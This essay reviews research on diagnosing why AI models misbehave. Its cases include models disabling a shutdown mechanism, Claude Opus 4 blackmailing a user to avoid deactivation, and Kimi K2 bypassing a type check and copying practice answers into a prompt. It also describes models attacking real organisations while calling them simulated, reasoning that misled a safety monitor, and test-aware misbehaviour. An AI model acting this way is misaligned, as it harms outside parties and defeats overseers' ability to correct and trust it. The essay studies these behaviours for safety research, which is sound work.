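*Model Incrimination*, a paper from the same project, tests a two-step method in six settings where models do something worrying. In the first step, investigators read the model's chain of thought and collect possible explanations. A chain of thought may leave out what really influenced the model, but it can suggest explanations that nobody would have guessed. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results when the real ones contained planted, defamatory claims about Anthropic, its developer. This looked like deception, but Anthropic found that the model took the claims for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate a model through the text it reads. It had been trained to ignore such attempts.

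Second, the investigators work out what each explanation predicts, change the instructions or the environment, and run the model again. This isn't always possible, because it requires a full record of the conversation and copies of the files as they were at the time. If the agent was using live websites, the investigators may have to have another model imitate the websites' responses.

These experiments can give misleading results. An edit meant to remove one influence may remove only part of it, or may change something else too. Removing one influence also makes no difference if another would have been enough on its own, as with the nephew's love and his hope of getting the house.

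Investigators have no independent record of why a model acted, so *Model Incrimination* uses agreement between independent experiments as its standard of evidence. Experiments are independent only if no single flaw could spoil them all. For example, if a model recognises that it is being tested, asking the same question in ten different wordings adds little evidence.

### A model that avoided a lot of work

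The essay's main example is Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. Researchers asked it to add a check to a software library, add a small marker file, and commit the file, which means saving it to the project's history. The check looks for type errors, such as treating a word as a number, and blocks the commit if it finds any. The library already contained many type errors, so Kimi could either fix them all or break its instructions to get the file past the check. It used a workaround in 13% of runs.

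Kimi's reasoning often included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work", which suggests laziness. But Kimi might have misunderstood what the user wanted. Someone who asks for one small file may not want changes all over the library.

If Kimi was avoiding work, it should use a workaround less often when there is less work to avoid. The researchers reduced the number of errors, and the rate at which Kimi used a workaround fell smoothly. This fits laziness, but it also partly fits the other explanation, because a model that thought the user wanted few changes might be willing to fix three errors but not three hundred. So the researchers also asked Kimi about the situation in the third person. If it had thought the errors should stay, it should sometimes have said so, but it never did.

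Together, the two results are good evidence that Kimi wasn't simply confused about the task, but weaker evidence about what it was thinking while it worked. People can give sound advice to others and still persuade themselves, halfway through a tedious job, that their own case is different. Kimi sometimes wrote that its approach was more proper than the user's, which may have been an excuse of this kind.

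The researchers then tested whether Kimi knew that the user would disapprove. They let it choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss the workaround, and a broad one, which would reveal it. Kimi chose the narrow review no more often after using a workaround than after fixing all the errors, whereas it should have chosen it more often if it was hiding something.

This doesn't prove that Kimi was innocent. It may have realised that the choice was a test, or may not have understood that a narrow review would protect it. It may also have been willing to cut corners but unwilling to hide it.

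Suppose we start with even odds that Kimi knew it was doing wrong. If it knew, suppose there is a 50% chance that one of these reasons would stop it from ever covering up in this test, and that otherwise it would eventually choose the narrow review to hide what it had done. If it didn't know, it would have nothing to hide. Then however many times we run the test without finding a cover-up, the probability that it knew can't fall below one third. To lower it further, we need a different test that the same reasons would not spoil.

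The essay therefore advises investigators to infer little from a failed prediction unless they have good reason to think the test would have worked. One such reason would be that the same test had already caught a model they knew was hiding something. The essay concludes that Kimi's laziness was real and that there is no substantial evidence of misalignment, but says this could easily be wrong.

### When the first explanation turned out to be wrong

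The essay lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour had a more innocent explanation. In one, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated why models solving maths problems had disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, despite being instructed not to. The models seemed unsure whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown was more important, and what had looked like self-preservation disappeared when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown came first.

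This is strong evidence against a powerful desire to keep running, because a model with that desire would have had just as much reason to resist after the clarification. It doesn't rule out a weak desire that affects what the model does only when its orders conflict. We could test for that by giving the models two conflicting instructions that have nothing to do with shutting them down. If they finish the maths problems just as often, we don't need self-preservation to explain what they did.

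In the best-known case, from 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models access to the emails of a fictional user who was planning to deactivate the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the plan. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* (2025) points out that most news coverage did not stress that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, said that if a model tried to email the chief executive instead, the researchers would add to the scenario that the chief executive was on a plane. Lynch defended this as a way of showing people what the risks look like. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had complained that many such studies lacked hypotheses and control conditions.

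*Understanding when and why agents scheme*, by Hopman, Elstner and colleagues, examines how scheming depends on the agent and its surroundings. One of their comparisons, reported in the forensics essay, used a blackmail test whose instructions told the model to analyse its situation and what this implied for its ability to continue pursuing its goals. When the researchers removed that line, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%.

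The line made a big difference, but it is less clear what this shows about the model's motives. The model may have read the line as an instruction to put its own goals first. Or it may already have wanted to avoid deletion, and the line made it think about that. If a clerk steals only on days when somebody mentions that the safe is open, the remark helps explain the theft, but it isn't the clerk's motive. Removing the line might therefore make the behaviour less frequent without removing the motive. Even without the line, Claude Opus 4.1 used blackmail in nearly one run in five.

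Researchers could test this further by keeping the line and removing the threat of deletion. If blackmail stayed at 86%, the model could hardly be doing it to avoid deletion. If it almost disappeared, the line probably worked by making the model consider the threat. They could also ask the model to analyse its situation without mentioning its goals, to see whether any request to reflect has the same effect. The essay also cites Macar and colleagues, who found that sentences about self-preservation in a model's reasoning had a negligible effect on how often it blackmailed. This counts against self-preservation as the motive, unless that motive can affect behaviour without appearing in the reasoning.

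Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests, though it still finds other worrying behaviour in new simulated settings. Better results on a well-known test are only weak evidence that a motive has gone, because the model may have lost just one way of acting on it.

### Evidence that some motives are real

The essay's ten cases were chosen to show that alarming behaviour can be innocent, so they don't show how often it is. Its investigations also found real motives, such as Kimi's laziness, though these were less dramatic than self-preservation. *Model Incrimination* found that reward hacking (getting a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend) was strategic in the most advanced models but not in weaker ones.

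In another case, researchers asked Kimi to write a prompt that would make an older model, GPT-3.5, better at maths in general. Kimi had a set of practice problems to check its progress, and it often wrote the answers to those problems into the prompt. When the researchers made it write down after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this, it stopped. The essay concludes that Kimi had shown poor judgement rather than reward hacking. This seems premature, because a person who knows he is cheating may also stop if he has to keep reporting on whether he is at risk of it. To distinguish the two explanations, we could have Kimi write notes about something irrelevant instead, or ask it afterwards to mark other models' prompts and see whether it objects to the same trick.

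Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles, and it was very hard to stop this by changing the instructions. But the cheating almost disappeared when its opponent was a human. The model has a fairly stable tendency to cheat that depends on whether its opponent is a person. It would be misleading to say simply that it wants to win by any means, or that it misunderstood the rules.

### Models that thought they were in a simulation

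In several incidents in 2026, models caused harm while stating in their output that nothing in their environment was real. Anthropic was testing their cybersecurity skills with exercises in which a model has to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's computers. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access, and models broke into the systems of real organisations.

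Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of these incidents in July. At the time, the company said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company also wrote to Congress blaming the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later backed away from that explanation. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they carried on once they were there.

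In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth incident and withdrew the earlier explanation. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs when its only evidence was the models' own reports of them.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of the model, which classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated the evidence as a sign of the real internet in only 1% of its actions. In 72%, it described what it saw as part of the simulation, and in the rest it did not address whether it was real.

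This shows that Mythos 5 could recognise the signs, but bias doesn't explain all of the difference, because the copies had not read the instructions saying that there was no internet access. An agent that has read those instructions has good reason to assume that a system that looks real is simulated.

However, enough contrary evidence should overcome such trust. Suppose the instructions made a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each new sign was twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. After ten independent signs, the odds would be about ten to one that the internet was real. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions, so it had many opportunities to see such signs.

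It could resist this conclusion only by supposing that the simulation was extremely good. In another of the incidents, an unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and decided that it was inside a complete replica. A perfect replica would produce every sign that the real internet does, so no such sign could count against the idea. The main reason to reject it is that hardly anyone would copy the whole internet for an exercise, which made the idea very unlikely to begin with.

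Training may help explain why the models believed they were in a simulation. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that is unsure may have learned to assume it is in one. Føllesdal advised attributing to people the beliefs they are likely to have formed from their experience, and by that standard we should take the models' statements about simulations fairly seriously. The conclusion that harmful actions are acceptable in a simulation needs further justification, especially for a model that can't reliably tell when it is in one.

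### Separating what the models believed from what they would risk

Anthropic next edited the records of the incidents and had the models continue from the edited versions. If Mythos 5 went ahead because it believed its targets were simulated, evidence that they were real should have stopped it. In replays that began just before it committed to its most harmful plan, such evidence raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It gave up its original route only when the record included an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet.

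Claude Opus 4.7, which caused another incident, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's website and the name was nearly the same as the fictional target's. Signs that the model had no permission therefore made a difference, while further evidence that the company was real did not.

| What the researchers added to the record | Replays in which the model acted on the outside system |
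|---|---|
| Mythos 5: nothing | about 45% |
| Mythos 5: signs that the system was real | about 45% |
| Mythos 5: a plain statement that it was real | 0% (by the original route) |
| Opus 4.7: nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7: a record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7: a notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| Opus 4.7: a note to the model forbidding access | 0% |

(Many of the actions counted for Opus 4.7 only read information. After the plain statement, Mythos 5 looked for a simulated way to carry out its plan in 22% of replays.)

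The results indicate fairly clearly that Opus 4.7 acted on a belief that it had permission, and had hardly considered whether this was true. When Anthropic asked whether it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time. When asked who had authorised it, and whether the authorisation covered a real company's systems, it always conceded that it had no such permission. The second question was rather leading, but the replays support the same interpretation.

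Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to interpret. The model may have been lying when it called the environment a simulation, but the replays can also be explained without a lie. Suppose it would carry on unless it was at least 90% sure that the target was real. Evidence that raised its estimate from 10% to 60% would then change what it said but not what it did, whereas a plain statement that the target was real would stop it. On this explanation, the model cared somewhat about not harming real people but was willing to take a large risk of doing so, which Anthropic calls recklessness.

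Another possibility is that the model mostly just continued what it was already doing. Anthropic tested this by inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were allowed. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since. The reminder's effect faded much faster than the intention of von Wright's traveller, who could keep intending to book a seat all week while thinking about other things.

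Mythos 5's stated beliefs also changed in suspicious ways. Shortly after committing to its most harmful plan, it acknowledged in up to about 88% of answers that it might be affecting real systems. This fell to about 15% well before it carried out the plan, though the evidence had not weakened. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic told it that nobody supervising the exercise would read them, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled down its actions only 7% of the time.

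Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. Mythos 5 called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of them the tools' output suggested that it was representing the environment as real. But these tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as only weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't express.

The forensics essay's two categories don't fit this case well. If Mythos 5 believed its targets were simulated, it didn't know it was going against anyone's wishes, so its actions were a mistake. Anthropic nevertheless calls its behaviour misaligned, because it reasoned in a biased way and took reckless risks. This seems right. A hunter who hears something in a bush, tells himself it must be a deer and fires has not knowingly shot at a person, but he hasn't made an innocent mistake either. We need a third category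 for agents that would have known they were doing harm if they had weighed the evidence fairly.

One good decision is also weak evidence of an agent's restraint. The research model eventually recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack, but when Anthropic ran it again from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. When Anthropic replaced the name with a fictional one, the model never stopped, so the name did matter. In other replays, Anthropic let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, and it always did so soon after discovering that its original target had gone offline. This suggests that it persisted partly because it had no acceptable way to give up.

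An agent's statements about its beliefs can mislead automatic monitors as well as people. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 50% of the model's actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated.

### Tests that a model recognises

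Anthropic simulated the incidents to find out how newer models would behave. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only when they had said the environment was a simulation. They were right, which makes the result hard to interpret. They might never do such things if they believed real people would suffer, or they might find reasons to call the real world a simulation, as Mythos 5 did.

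In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers think (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). This probably sometimes makes models look better than they are, but the forensics essay also describes Gemini models that realised which kind of misbehaviour a test was meant to detect and then deliberately misbehaved. Others treated a test as a puzzle that called for an unconventional solution. So if a model knows it is being tested, its behaviour, good or bad, is not a reliable guide to what it would do otherwise.

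UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* contrasts tests of behaviour with tests of ability, which measure what models can do. Solving a hard problem in a test shows that a model has the ability to solve it, but behaving well in a test shows only that the model can behave well.

Evidence from outside a simulation comes from a test by AISI in July 2026, during which Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that in this case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports AISI and Anthropic's October findings that Mythos 5 carried on even when told that its target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test, and that it often acknowledged that it might do harm. This behaviour is much closer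 to the essay's definition of misalignment. It also means that we can't generalise from the earlier replays, where a plain statement was enough to make the same model abandon its route.

Anthropic ran several models from one point in the record of that incident. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, and three other models did so in 0–13%. If the situation alone had caused the attack, the other models should have attacked about as often, so this is good evidence that Mythos 5 had a disposition the others lacked or had to a lesser degree. The comparison is weaker because all the replays continued from what Mythos 5 had already done, and a model may be more inclined to continue its own plan than another model's.

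AISI also found that the model's reasoning frequently treated real targets as simulated in order to justify attacking them. A defender of Mythos 5 could therefore still say that it read the warnings but didn't believe them. We can always keep a claim about an agent's aims by attributing different beliefs to it, as with the driver and the two roads. But here the defender has to suppose that the model disbelieved repeated, explicit statements from the people running the test while relying on the rest of what they told it.

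### Doubts about the investigations themselves

Anthropic was investigating its own models, and its staff sometimes disagreed about how to interpret the evidence, including what it means for a model to hold a belief. The company has arranged for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the incidents independently.

Thezvi notes that METR has also questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk report while affirming that the risk is low. These judgements are compatible because a conclusion can be right even if the method is too weak to establish it.

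A low risk doesn't necessarily mean that a model's motives are good, either. If a model has caused no catastrophe because it couldn't, we can learn little from its record about whether it would if it could. For a similar reason, Cano Córdoba and colleagues declined to draw conclusions about their simulated car when its choices had made little difference to whether it hit the pedestrian.

A more basic doubt about model forensics is that most of its successes so far have been innocent explanations. A method that found innocent explanations whether or not the model was innocent would have had the same successes. The forensics essay suggests testing the method on pairs of agents that do the same harmful thing for different reasons, which the researchers already know.

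In a rough test of investigation methods, researchers gave two agents the task of repaying a friend. Both agents sent the money to an address that differed from the friend's by one letter. The first agent had secret instructions to send money to the wrong address. The second was only trying to repay the friend, but the researchers edited its records afterwards so that the wrong address appeared throughout. A good investigation should incriminate the first agent and clear the second. The payments are identical, but an investigator could rerun both agents with the friend's correct address in the request. The second agent should then pay the friend, and the first should still send the money to the wrong address, unless it suspects that someone is checking.
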